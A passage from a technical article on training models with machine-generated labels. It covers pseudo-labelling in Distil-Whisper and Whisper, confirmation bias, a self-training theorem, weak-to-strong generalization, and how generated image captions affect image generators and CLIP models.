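The nine datasets already had transcripts, but their formatting conventions differed, so the student trained on Whisper's consistent output instead. Part of its training objective was to match the probabilities that Whisper gave to every possible next token. These include information missing from the final text, such as that "their" was nearly as likely as "there".

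The student kept all of Whisper's encoder, which processes the sound, but only 2 of the 32 layers in the decoder, which writes the text. It had about half as many parameters as Whisper and ran 5.8 times as fast. On short recordings from datasets it had not trained on, its word error rate was within one percentage point of Whisper's. On long recordings its error rate was 0.1 points lower, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to fewer hallucinations (words that nobody spoke). The filter probably helped, since transcripts with invented passages were the most likely to fail it. Other students have outperformed Whisper by more. *uDistil-Whisper* (2024), which filters pseudo-labels without any existing transcripts, cites one that beat its teacher on average across Arabic dialects.

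OpenAI has since trained Whisper on its own output. The model card for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3* lists 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours transcribed by large-v2, so 80% of the training data had pseudo-labels. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *openai-whisper-large-v3*, it makes 10% to 20% fewer errors than large-v2 in many languages. The pseudo-labels may not account for all of the improvement, because large-v3 also had more weakly labelled audio and a finer representation of the sound.

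OpenAI's two decisions are compatible because the transcripts it removed came from unknown and mostly weaker systems with conspicuous stylistic quirks, while the ones it added came from a single strong model whose style it wanted.

### Random and systematic errors

A student can outperform its teacher, as large-v3 did. This is partly because evenly spread errors cancel out, as in the earlier bird-name example.

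Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of each of ten kinds of animal, and the teacher labels 70% of them correctly, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Of the 1,000 cat photographs, 700 get the label "cat", and each wrong label appears about 33 times. If nothing in a photograph shows whether the teacher mislabelled it, the student's best prediction for any cat is "cat". The student can therefore approach 100% accuracy even though 3,000 of its 10,000 training labels are false. With $K$ classes and evenly spread errors, the true class is the most frequent label whenever the teacher's accuracy is above $1/K$. In this example, 11% accuracy would be enough in principle, though the student would need far more photographs to detect such a small lead.

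A second teacher might make only one kind of mistake. Among the 1,000 dogs are 100 huskies, and it labels 60 of them as wolves. Only 60 of its 10,000 labels are wrong, so its accuracy is 99.4%. But a student that can recognise huskies as a group will learn to call them all wolves, because most of them are labelled "wolf". The student's accuracy is 99.0%, and its error rate on huskies is 100%, compared with the teacher's 60%.

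| | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 70% | close to 100% |
| 60% of huskies called wolves | 99.4% | 99.0% |

So the much worse teacher produces the better student. The husky error also depends on whether the student can distinguish huskies from other dogs. If it couldn't, it would learn from 940 "dog" labels and 60 "wolf" labels as if they belonged to one group, and would correctly label them all "dog".

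Both calculations assume that the student learns the most frequent label for each kind of image. A large network trained for long enough can instead memorise each image's label, and then even random errors no longer cancel out.

### Confirmation bias

When a network labels its own training data, the errors it has memorised come back as labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term "confirmation bias" for overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. Training on a wrong label makes the network more confident in it, so the network predicts it again in the next round and becomes harder to correct.

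The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave the network true labels for either 500 or 4,000 training images and hid the labels of the rest. The network first trained on the labelled images for ten passes. It then trained on all the images, and after each pass the team replaced the pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions. These were soft labels, which keep the probability of each class instead of only the top choice.

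They also tried two remedies. One was to put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labels in about 50,000 images, a batch would otherwise contain only one on average, and the network's own guesses would dominate. The other remedy, mixup, blends two random images $x_p$ and $x_q$ and their labels in the same proportion $\delta$:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta) x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta) y_q$$

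An image blended from 70% cat and 30% truck has the label "70% cat, 30% truck", so the network is trained less often to predict one class with complete certainty.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

The plain loop worked reasonably well with 4,000 labels, but with 500 it got more than half the images wrong. A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had an error of 43.64%, so adding tens of thousands of pseudo-labelled images seems to have increased the error. The comparison is rough because the 43.64% figure comes from a different set of test images and from training with some extra safeguards. With both remedies, the loop had an error of 13.68% using the same 500 labels.

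Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was about images it got wrong. In the plain loop this certainty rose sharply during training, and the remedies kept it lower. So in any loop that filters by confidence, once a network has trained on its own mistakes, they can pass the threshold as easily as its correct labels.

More true labels per batch did not always help. Raising the number from 16 to 64 increased the error with 500 labels to 19.40%, presumably because the network saw the same few images too often. The two remedies also worked less well in some networks. Even with both, one network with a different design had an error of 29.50% until the team added further safeguards against overfitting.

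### A theorem on self-training

Under some conditions, a student is guaranteed to improve on its teacher. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* for classifiers that fit the teacher's labels and give consistent predictions when an image changes slightly, such as by a small shift or crop. Two images count as neighbours if such changes could turn both into the same picture.

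The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Every example has exactly one true label.
- The teacher mislabels less than a third of each class.
- Within a class, errors have plenty of neighbours. Any set of images no larger than the teacher's worst share of errors in a class must have a neighbourhood, counting the set itself, more than three times as large as the set (or covering the whole class). Wei and colleagues call this expansion.
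- Slight changes rarely alter the true class. The share of images for which they can do so is at most $\mu$. This is the separation assumption.

Let $c$ be the expansion factor, or 1 divided by the teacher's worst error rate in any class if that is smaller. The student $\hat{G}$ that best meets the training objective then has an error of at most

$$\text{Err}(\hat{G}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}(G_{\text{pl}}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

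where $G_{\text{pl}}$ is the teacher. If the teacher mislabels 10% of every class, $c$ is 6 and $\mu$ is zero, the student's error is at most 4%. As $c$ falls towards 3, the guaranteed improvement disappears.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. If the student copied a large set of the teacher's mistakes, it would have to give the same wrong labels to the neighbours of those images, because its predictions are consistent. By the expansion assumption, there are many such neighbours, and the teacher labelled most of them correctly. The student would therefore contradict more of the teacher's labels by copying the mistakes than by correcting them, so copying can't be the best solution.

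The husky example violates the expansion assumption. If huskies look unlike other dogs, the 60 mislabelled ones have only other huskies as neighbours. Adding those neighbours expands the set from 60 to at most 100, a factor of 1.67, but the theorem requires a factor of more than 3. There are too few correctly labelled neighbours to outweigh the mistakes.

The bound is also conservative, because it must hold for the worst arrangement of errors that the assumptions allow. For the teacher that is right 70% of the time, $c$ can be at most 3.33, so the best guarantee is that the student's error falls from 30% to about 26%. Based on the earlier label count, the student's error could fall almost to zero if the teacher's errors were truly random.

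Captions fit the assumptions badly. An image has many correct descriptions, so two neighbouring images can have different captions without either being wrong, which makes it less clear what it would mean to outvote a false one. Separation is doubtful as well. A slight crop rarely changes whether an image shows a dog or a wolf, but it can make a detailed caption false by removing a stop sign at the edge or cutting a group of five people to four. Long captions may also exceed the limit on errors. If a caption makes ten claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, only about 60% of captions are entirely correct.

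One could apply the theorem to a single claim at a time, such as whether a picture contains a stop sign, since that has one true answer. But a caption that doesn't mention a stop sign isn't a "no stop sign" label, and captioners tend to omit the same kinds of things from similar pictures, so the neighbours that should correct an omission would often share it. Students could still improve on their captioners, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

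### Weak teachers and strong students

A student may also know things that its teacher does not. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a model of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what it could achieve. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

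$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as with true labels scores 1.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. On chess puzzles, students barely outperformed the smallest teachers.

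The team ran one experiment with images, which is closer to captioning. The teacher, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The students were two versions of DINO, a model that had learned visual features from images without labels. The team trained only a simple classifier on top of those features.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with true labels | Gap recovered |
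|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| Larger DINO (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The larger student outperformed its teacher by a wider margin, but it also lost more accuracy from training on the teacher's labels instead of true ones. With AlexNet's labels, the loss was more than ten percentage points. A teacher's errors can therefore greatly reduce a student's accuracy even when the student outperforms the teacher.

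Another experiment by Burns and colleagues showed the same contrast as the animal example. They trained simple classifiers on features from a language model and let the teacher use only some of the features available to the student. The student could reproduce the teacher's decisions exactly, including the errors, and hardly improved on them. When the team replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

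In a more extreme test, the team wrote the teacher's answer into each question as somebody's opinion. This made the teacher trivial to copy, and the share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A captioner's set phrases and habitual omissions may be similarly easy for a student to learn, although this experiment did not involve captions.

Students also copied more errors as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before one full pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. Finding that peak requires true labels, which a developer in this position would not have.

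One remedy was to add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the weakest teacher and strongest student on the language tasks, this raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80%. Reinforcing the student's own predictions helped here because GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. In the work on confirmation bias, where such reinforcement was the problem, the CIFAR-10 network had learned nearly everything from a few hundred labels. When the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher, the extra term did not help and sometimes did harm.

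Filtering by the teacher's confidence was less successful. The team kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% correct on questions with two possible answers, but not once they were 70% to 80% correct. By then, the loss of data presumably offset the benefit of cleaner labels.

Repeating the loop also had mixed results. In chess, the team trained two models of intermediate size in turn, each on labels from the model before it, and the final student did better than when it trained directly on the first teacher's labels. This method gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences. These chains were short, and each student was stronger than the last. But repeating a loop between generators that train mostly on each other's output risks model collapse.

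*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later examined the same set-up mathematically and tested the results on language models and small neural networks. It found that the student is limited by the training objective and by the quality of the teacher, which needs to be accurate and to have confidence that matches how often it is right. The student should also not train for too long on the teacher's labels, which fits the falling accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed. For predicting quantities instead of classes, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least the amount on which the two disagree, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed gain.

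### Filters that share the teacher's blind spots

A filter could remove the systematic errors that a student would otherwise learn, but only if it can recognise them. BLIP's captioner and filter started as copies of one model, and Li and colleagues tested what happens if the two also share most of their parameters during fine-tuning. The filter then rejected 8% of the generated captions instead of 25%. The model trained on the resulting captions found the right caption for 79.8% of photographs, compared with 80.6% when the captioner and filter were separate, so the lower rejection rate did not reflect better captions. Using only one of the two components gave 79.1% or 79.7%, which is barely lower than the result with shared parameters. Li and colleagues attribute the lower rejection rate to confirmation bias, because a model is less likely to reject a caption that came from its own parameters.

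Suppose a captioner writes 1,000 captions and 200 contain an error. Half of these errors are random slips, and half come from a weakness such as confusing two species. In this example, the filters below never reject a correct caption.

| | Random errors left | Systematic errors left | Share of errors that are systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Filter that catches 80% of both kinds | 20 | 20 | 50% |
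| Filter with the captioner's weakness | 20 | 100 | 83% |

The last filter cuts the number of errors from 200 to 120, but it removes mainly random errors, many of which would have cancelled out in training anyway, and leaves every systematic one. A developer who looked only at the total would overestimate how much the filter helps the student. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the captions are good or that the filter misses the same things as the captioner.

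BLIP's filter was separate from its captioner, but both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same COCO captions. If those captions say "bird" for every species, neither model learns much about telling a kingbird from a goldfinch. Segment Anything's filters depended even more on the teacher, since both used SAM's own outputs. A wrong mask could pass if SAM predicted it confidently and consistently. Some protection came from the earlier stages, in which annotators added objects the model had missed, and from the human check of 50,000 masks.

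Distil-Whisper's filter used a more independent source of information. It compared Whisper's output with existing transcripts, so it could catch even errors that Whisper made with complete confidence. Those transcripts also contained errors, which must have caused the filter to reject some good pseudo-labels. But a sentence that Whisper invented could pass only if the existing transcript had nearly the same words. Web text can rarely check image captions this well. The words "Western Kingbird" in the web text can show that a caption naming a goldfinch is wrong, but not that the caption invented a branch or left out a second bird.

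## What do models gain and lose when generated captions replace web text?

Generated captions make image generators follow prompts more closely and help CLIP models match images with descriptions. The main loss is specific names, such as "Western Kingbird". Image generators can also produce plainer and less varied pictures when the prompt is short. The size of these effects depends heavily on how much web text stays in the mixture. The clearest measurements come from experiments that keep the images fixed and change only the text.

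### The RECAP experiment

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues ran such an experiment at Google while OpenAI was working on DALL-E 3 (*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, 2023). Their method, RECAP, starts with PaLI, a Google captioner that wrote accurate but terse captions. People wrote a short and a more detailed caption for each of 100 images, and the team fine-tuned PaLI on these. The fine-tuned model then recaptioned 10 million photographs from LAION, a public collection of web images with their alt text. The team trained the open image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 for another 250,000 steps on these photographs, with an equal mix of short and long generated captions.

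Measuring the effect of generated captions requires a control model trained for the same number of steps on the same photographs, but with their alt text. Without that control, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the captions or just from more training on good photographs.

| | Starting model | More training, alt text | More training, generated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 17.87 | 17.53 | 14.84 |
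| Accuracy on requested objects | 78.90 | 78.99 | 84.34 |
| Counting error (lower is better) | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| Accuracy on positions | 57.60 | 57.40 | 62.42 |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns each image into a vector, and each set is summarised by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its vectors:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

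Here $r$ stands for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones. A low FID means the two sets look alike as a whole, but it does not show whether any particular image matches its prompt.

The team therefore also asked people to pick out the images that strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities. On 200 prompts from COCO, the share of successful images rose from 29.25% for the starting model to 48.06% with generated captions, compared with 33.4% for the control. On the harder DrawBench prompts, it rose from 15.6% to 22.1%, while the control fell to 13.2%. The RECAP model rated here had trained for a million steps, and the team doesn't say whether the control had trained for as long, so the automatic measures are a fairer comparison.

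RECAP's gains seem to have two sources. Training only on short captions gave an FID of 14.85 but hardly improved object accuracy, which reached 79.81. Training only on long captions gave a worse FID, 15.61, but an object accuracy of 84.59. Segalis and colleagues explain that short captions reduce the mismatch between training and use because they most closely resemble the COCO prompts, while long captions give the model more information about each image. Training on a mixture of short and long captions gave nearly the full benefit of both.

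The improvement in FID has not held up in other experiments. Li and colleagues, who recaptioned the billion images of DataComp-1B, trained a generator on different mixtures of web text and their long captions. With COCO's short human-written captions as prompts, FID was 32.5 after training on web text alone and 37.6 after training on generated captions alone. With long prompts from their own captioner, FID was 36.2 after training on web text alone and 27.8 after training on generated captions alone. This is the same mismatch as in the i1 experiments.

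Li, Zou and colleagues at Amazon found a similar split in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) when they replaced the web text with a generic generated caption half of the time. Faithfulness to the prompt, measured by having a model answer questions about each picture, rose from 0.810 to 0.835, but image quality worsened slightly, with FID rising from 17.9 to 18.9. Better prompt following is therefore a more dependable gain than better image quality.

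### Plainer pictures from short prompts

RECAP compared only a few kinds of caption, and its test prompts were all fairly short. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues, 2025), from Adobe and several German institutions, varied both the captions and the prompts. Each training run started from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and made four passes over the same one million LAION images in the same order, with only the captions changed between runs.

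The first comparison used the original web text and three sets of dense captions from vision-language models with 7, 34 and 76 billion parameters. The researchers tested each generator on more than 1,000 very short prompts. To separate the effect of length from that of content, they also used three longer versions of each prompt, which GPT-4o had written about the same subject. Each generator made ten pictures for every short or longer prompt, over 40,000 in total.

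The team scored prompt following with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between generated images. An aesthetics classifier rated how attractive the images were. The team measured variety by how much images from the same prompt differed.

The generator followed prompts better when its training captions came from a stronger captioner, and captions from the largest captioner worked better than web text at every prompt length. Captions from the two smaller captioners helped less. On the shortest prompts, they left the generator worse than it was before the extra training, and worse than one trained on the web text.

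The generator trained on web text, though, produced the most attractive pictures. This surprised the team, since every generator was trained on the same images. The difference was largest for the shortest prompts, where the generator trained on the best dense captions often produced bland pictures with grey backgrounds. Its pictures for "fog rolling into New York City" also varied much less than those of the web-text generator.

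Brack and colleagues offer two plausible explanations for the blandness. If every training caption describes the background, the generator gets little practice at choosing one itself, and they think it falls back on the most generic choice. They also suggest that a small generator has limited capacity for two competing tasks. A noisy caption contains little information about the image, so the generator mostly learns what attractive images look like, while a detailed caption makes it use more of its capacity to connect words with objects. They didn't test larger generators, which should be less affected if the capacity explanation is right.

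The loss almost disappeared when the largest captioner wrote captions of random length, one per image. The generator trained on these captions had the best PickScores overall, made much more attractive pictures from short prompts, and lost less variety. On a separate benchmark, GenAI-Bench, it scored 0.650 for prompt following, slightly below the 0.658 for long captions alone and above the 0.602 for web text.

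Other ways of making captions more varied helped less. More random word choice by the captioner (a higher sampling temperature) slightly improved the images' looks and variety. Using a new caption in each pass through the data brought no clear benefit. Having the captioner write as one of 20 characters, such as a photographer, a biologist or a poet, clearly hurt prompt following. Writing in character probably makes captions less accurate, whereas varying their length gives the generator practice with the kinds of prompts people type.

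The set-up somewhat favours web text, because Stable Diffusion 1.1 had already learned from LAION's web text. This earlier training may also explain why the generator trained on the best long captions still followed short prompts well, unlike the generator in the i1 experiments.

### What CLIP models lose

The loss of names shows up most clearly in CLIP models, because they can classify images by class name alone. For each class, a developer writes a short text such as "a photo of a goldfinch", and the model picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. This method, called zero-shot classification, works only if the model has learned what the names refer to. In retrieval, another common test, the model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

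Li and colleagues trained the same CLIP model eleven times, each time with a different share of generated captions. They tested zero-shot classification on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and retrieval on COCO and Flickr30K, another set of photographs with human-written captions. The last column below averages four retrieval scores, image-to-text and text-to-image on each dataset.

| Generated captions in training | ImageNet accuracy | Average retrieval score |
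|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| 10% | 69.2% | 63.4% |
| 20% | 69.2% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| 60% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 58.4% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 36.0% | 53.7% |

Classification accuracy never improved as generated captions replaced web text, and it fell faster as their share rose. It dropped 22 percentage points when the share went from 90% to 100%. Retrieval was best with a mixture of the two, and it was worse with generated captions alone than with web text alone.

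Keeping 10% web text may make so much difference because the main phase of training used 2.56 billion examples, so 10% is still about 256 million web captions. That is nearly two thirds of the number in OpenAI's original CLIP dataset.

Li and colleagues chose a mixture with 20% generated captions for their later experiments. This mixture lowered ImageNet accuracy by half a point and raised retrieval by 3.4 points. A larger text encoder, the part of CLIP that turns text into vectors, brought ImageNet accuracy back up to 69.8%. But they did not train a model with the larger encoder on web text alone, so the mixture may still lower ImageNet accuracy at that size.

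The gain was much larger for long texts. On Urban1K, a set of 1,000 city scenes with long captions, the model trained on the 20% mixture found the right image for a caption 87.3% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the model trained on web text. GPT-4V wrote those test captions, so they are probably closer in style to generated training captions than a person's descriptions would be. The gain was smaller, from 57.1% to 66.4%, on a test of matching attributes to the right objects, which is less affected by this problem.

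### Where the names go

The drop on ImageNet probably occurs mainly because generated captions leave out specific names. If the caption for a picture of a Western Kingbird is only "a small gray and yellow bird", training on it doesn't move the vector for "Western Kingbird" closer to the picture's vector, so a CLIP model trained on such captions would do badly on that class in a test.

Generated captions lose place names in the same way. The captioner described a photograph with the web caption "Eldora Speedway" as a group of race cars on a dirt track. It kept the name of a café called Van Gogh only because the name was on a sign it could read.

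Noun counts suggest that these examples are typical. The supplement to *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* reports that generated captions had more words but fewer nouns on average than web captions, mainly because they had fewer proper nouns. When the Amazon team added generated captions to the web text of 250 million images, the number of nouns per image rose from 7.0 to 12.8. The number of different nouns across the dataset rose only from 1.2 million to 1.3 million, so most nouns in the new captions already appeared in the web text of other images. In a second dataset, of 360 million images, the number of different nouns grew more, from 680,000 to 1.1 million.

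The Amazon team concluded that generated captions alone are not enough to train a general-purpose image generator. i1's high scores with almost no web text do not necessarily contradict this, because a benchmark such as GenEval tests only common objects. A generator could do well on it without having learned the name of any bird species or racetrack.

*ALIP* (2023) provides more direct evidence that models trained on generated captions lose the link between image and name. It compares two CLIP models, one trained on the web text of 10 million images and the other on generated captions for the same images. In one test, the researchers froze each model's image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its vectors, using labelled examples. The model trained on generated captions matched or beat the other on every dataset except one of car models. But it did far worse in zero-shot classification,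 where it had to rely on the class names. Its image encoder could evidently distinguish most of the classes, so the model mainly lacked their names.

Lost names are probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also trained a model on texts that joined the web caption and the generated caption. These texts kept every name from the web captions, but ImageNet accuracy was only 43.3%. The class names in the test are short, and a model that has seen only long texts may handle them badly. A long text also contains many other words that help match it to its image, so the model may learn less about each name.

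*CLIPS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that short generated captions generally train CLIP much better than full-length ones. Its method gives the text encoder only part of each generated caption and trains a separate text decoder to write the full caption from the image and its web text, so the long description still contributes to training. The captions in the ALIP experiment were already short, mostly 10 to 15 tokens, so length can't explain the poor zero-shot results there. Missing names and excessive length each seem to make generated captions less effective for training.

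### The benefit shrinks with more data

A larger collection of web text is more likely to include rare names. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* tests whether generated captions remain useful as the dataset grows. The researchers took almost unfiltered pools of 12.8 million, 128 million and 1.28 billion web images, captioned them with BLIP2, a successor to BLIP, and trained CLIP models on different selections of the data. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

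| Training text | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| All generated captions | 7.6% | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Best-matching 30% of web text | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Best-matching 50% of generated captions | 8.0% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
| Best 30% of web text, plus well-matched generated captions for other images | 7.6% | 31.7% | 59.8% |

Here, the CLIP score measures how well a caption matches its image. In the two smaller pools, generated captions beat the best web text. In the largest pool, filtered web text was about five points ahead of filtered generated captions. Mixing the two was still better than using either alone, but a filter that also selected images similar to those in ImageNet made a bigger difference. With that filter, web text alone reached 63.1%, and adding generated captions raised this to 64.3%.

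In a small pool, discarding 70% of the images leaves too little data, and generated captions make the discarded images useful again. A pool of over a billion still has plenty of well-captioned images after filtering. Limited variety in the generated captions may also play a part. As the number of captions increased, the number of different nouns and three-word sequences grew more slowly in the generated text than in the web text, probably because the captioner reuses phrases for similar images. Retrieval continued to benefit from generated captions in pools of every size, which makes sense because it depends more on describing a scene than on naming it.

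Li and colleagues' model lost almost half its accuracy when generated captions replaced all the web text. Here, with unfiltered text, the same change improved accuracy slightly, even in the largest pool. Part of the reason must be that Li and colleagues used DataComp-1B, which was already filtered, so its web text was better to begin with. BLIP2's captions are also short, and they often include names because BLIP2 itself learned from web text. It captioned one used car "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", while the web caption called the car a 2003 Mercedes-Benz C240. BLIP2's caption was a year off, but it was much more specific than a generic caption such as "a car in a parking lot".

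Fine-tuning BLIP2 on COCO's human-written captions removed some of this specificity. The new caption for the same car described a blue Mercedes parked next to yellow cars. Fine-tuning raised BLIP2's score on a standard captioning benchmark from 80.6 to 119.7. But training CLIP on the fine-tuned model's captions for the 128 million images, instead of the original model's, lowered its ImageNet score from 28.1% to 22.7%, while raising its Flickr retrieval score from 50.7% to 54.9%. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of different three-word sequences in a sample of a million captions by more than a quarter. People describing COCO photographs rarely use names, so a captioner that writes more like them can produce captions that are worse for teaching names to other models.

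### Vision-language models

Vision-language models seem to gain more consistently from generated captions, at least on the usual benchmarks. *OpenVision* (2025) describes a family of image encoders for such models, trained partly by predicting generated captions. Training on the original web captions instead lowered scores on most benchmarks. These benchmarks largely test whether a model can read text in an image, identify common objects or work out where things are. Detailed captions are good training for those skills, and a model that knew far fewer rare names could still score nearly as well.

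*PerceptionLM* (Cho, Madotto and colleagues, 2025) examined how much generated data can improve a vision-language model. The team, mostly at Meta, used only open models to generate 66.1 million training examples, so that others could trace where the labels came from. The examples include captions and question-answer pairs for photographs, charts, documents and videos. For videos, one model captioned single frames, another captioned the clip, and a language model merged these captions with any existing information about the video.

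They trained models of several sizes on these examples together with 6.5 million human-labelled ones, and tested them after every 2 million examples. The best results for each amount of computing power $C$ roughly followed a power law:

$$\text{error} = (\beta C)^{\alpha}$$

The more negative the exponent $\alpha$, the faster the error falls as computing power increases. With $\alpha = -0.15$, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by $10^{-0.15}$, or about 0.71. The last two columns of the table below follow from the exponents.

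| Type of task | Exponent | Error with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text and documents | −0.20 | 63% of the original | 32 times |
| General questions about videos | −0.15 | 71% | about 100 times |
| Questions about natural images | −0.11 | 78% | about 550 times |
| Hard video tasks | −0.03 | 93% | about 10 billion times |

The last figure illustrates how flat the curve is and is not a forecast. The seven hard video tasks include identifying exactly how a person performs an action, when an event happens, and what happens over the course of a long video. Cho and colleagues conclude that more generated data helps only with established, basic tasks. They suspect that the models that wrote the labels were trained on data that lacked the knowledge the hard tasks require. For example, if a captioner cannot tell which way a hand turns a screw,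 another model won't learn to do so from more of its captions.

The exponents don't isolate the effect of generated data, because the models also grew and some of the training data had human labels. Small models might struggle with these tasks even with perfect labels. Still, the team found the evidence convincing enough to collect about 2.8 million human-labelled examples. For most of these, a model proposed questions about details in short clips, such as the direction of a movement or the number of repetitions. People then checked the answers and replaced the wrong ones.

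### Keeping the names

Web text and generated captions have complementary strengths, so several teams have tried to combine them in one caption. *CapsFusion* (2023) notes that generated captions are well formed but often lack real-world details, and uses a language model to merge each one with the web text. *VeCLIP* (2023) also merges the two with a language model, after a captioner has described the image without receiving the web text, so misleading text cannot influence the description. However, the language model does not receive the image, so it cannot directly check which of two conflicting texts is right.

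A stronger captioner can describe an image in detail while keeping names from the original web text. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to recaption a billion images, giving it each image with its alt text and web page title. The new captions had a median length of 57 words, compared with 7 for the alt text, and could keep names that were not visible in the picture. One describes a mostly full VCA Stadium in Nagpur, India, and another identifies a building as the Pampa shrine in Hampi.

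On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions, a CLIP model trained on these captions found the right image for 94.5% of the test descriptions, compared with 58.4% for OpenAI's CLIP. But Stone and colleagues had also replaced CLIP's small text encoder with a pretrained language model and added training examples with deliberately wrong captions, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the new captions. DOCCI also tests detailed description, which generated captions improve anyway, and is a weak test of whether the model learned more names.

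*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) instead fine-tunes the captioner to include more knowledge. Vision-language models trained on its captions for 100 million images clearly outperformed those trained on alt text or on other generated captions. The paper does not use the captions to train an image generator from scratch.

*OpenVision 2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, is the closest follow-up to the ImageNet result. It captioned DataComp-1B again with the same kind of captioner, but this time gave the captioner the original alt text and sampled its words more randomly. An image encoder trained only to predict these captions roughly matched the first OpenVision encoder, which had used both web text and generated captions. In one comparison, the new encoder scored 59.0 against 57.7 on questions about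 text in images and 69.3 against 69.5 on a broader test. Training also took about a third less time.

This suggests that captions informed by alt text can replace separate web captions for training a vision-language model. It doesn't show whether they would narrow the 34-point gap on ImageNet, because OpenVision 2 has no text encoder to compare an image with class names as CLIP does, and its training method changed along with the captions. A direct test would train the CLIP model of Li and colleagues on the new captions alone and see how far above 36.0% it scores. Mixing in original captions has been shown to shrink the gap, to half a point with 80% web text.

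The captioners for MOSS-Image and Z-Image also receive more than the image, but both generators differ from their competitors in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't settle the question either. Alt text also can supply a name only if somebody wrote it down.

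## How do a captioner's mistakes reach the model trained on its captions?

A captioner's mistakes change which images a generator connects with each word. Let $p(x)$ be the share of training images that look like $x$, and $q(t \mid x)$ the probability that the captioner writes the text $t$ for such an image. A generator that fits its training data perfectly will draw $x$ for the prompt $t$ with probability

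$$q(x \mid t) = \frac{p(x)\,q(t \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,q(t \mid x')}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so $q(x \mid t)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,q(t \mid x)$. The formula does not depend on what $t$ means in English. The generator therefore learns to associate a word with whatever images the captioner applied it to, and common images count for more than rare ones.

A fairly accurate captioner can be a bad source of rare names. Suppose a dataset has 900 photographs of a common bird and 100 of a rare one. The captioner gives the rare name to 10% of the common birds and the common name to 60% of the rare ones.

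| | Captioned with the common name | Captioned with the rare name |
|---|---|---|
| 900 common birds | 810 | 90 |
| 100 rare birds | 60 | 40 |

The captioner names 850 of the 1,000 birds correctly, an accuracy of 85%. But 90 of the 130 captions that use the rare bird's name, or 69%, are on images of the common bird. There are so many common birds that mislabeling 10% of them produces more false uses of the rare name than true ones. A generator trained on these captions would draw the wrong bird about two times in three when asked for the rare one, but only 7% of the time when asked for the common one.

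### Why generators forgive less than classifiers

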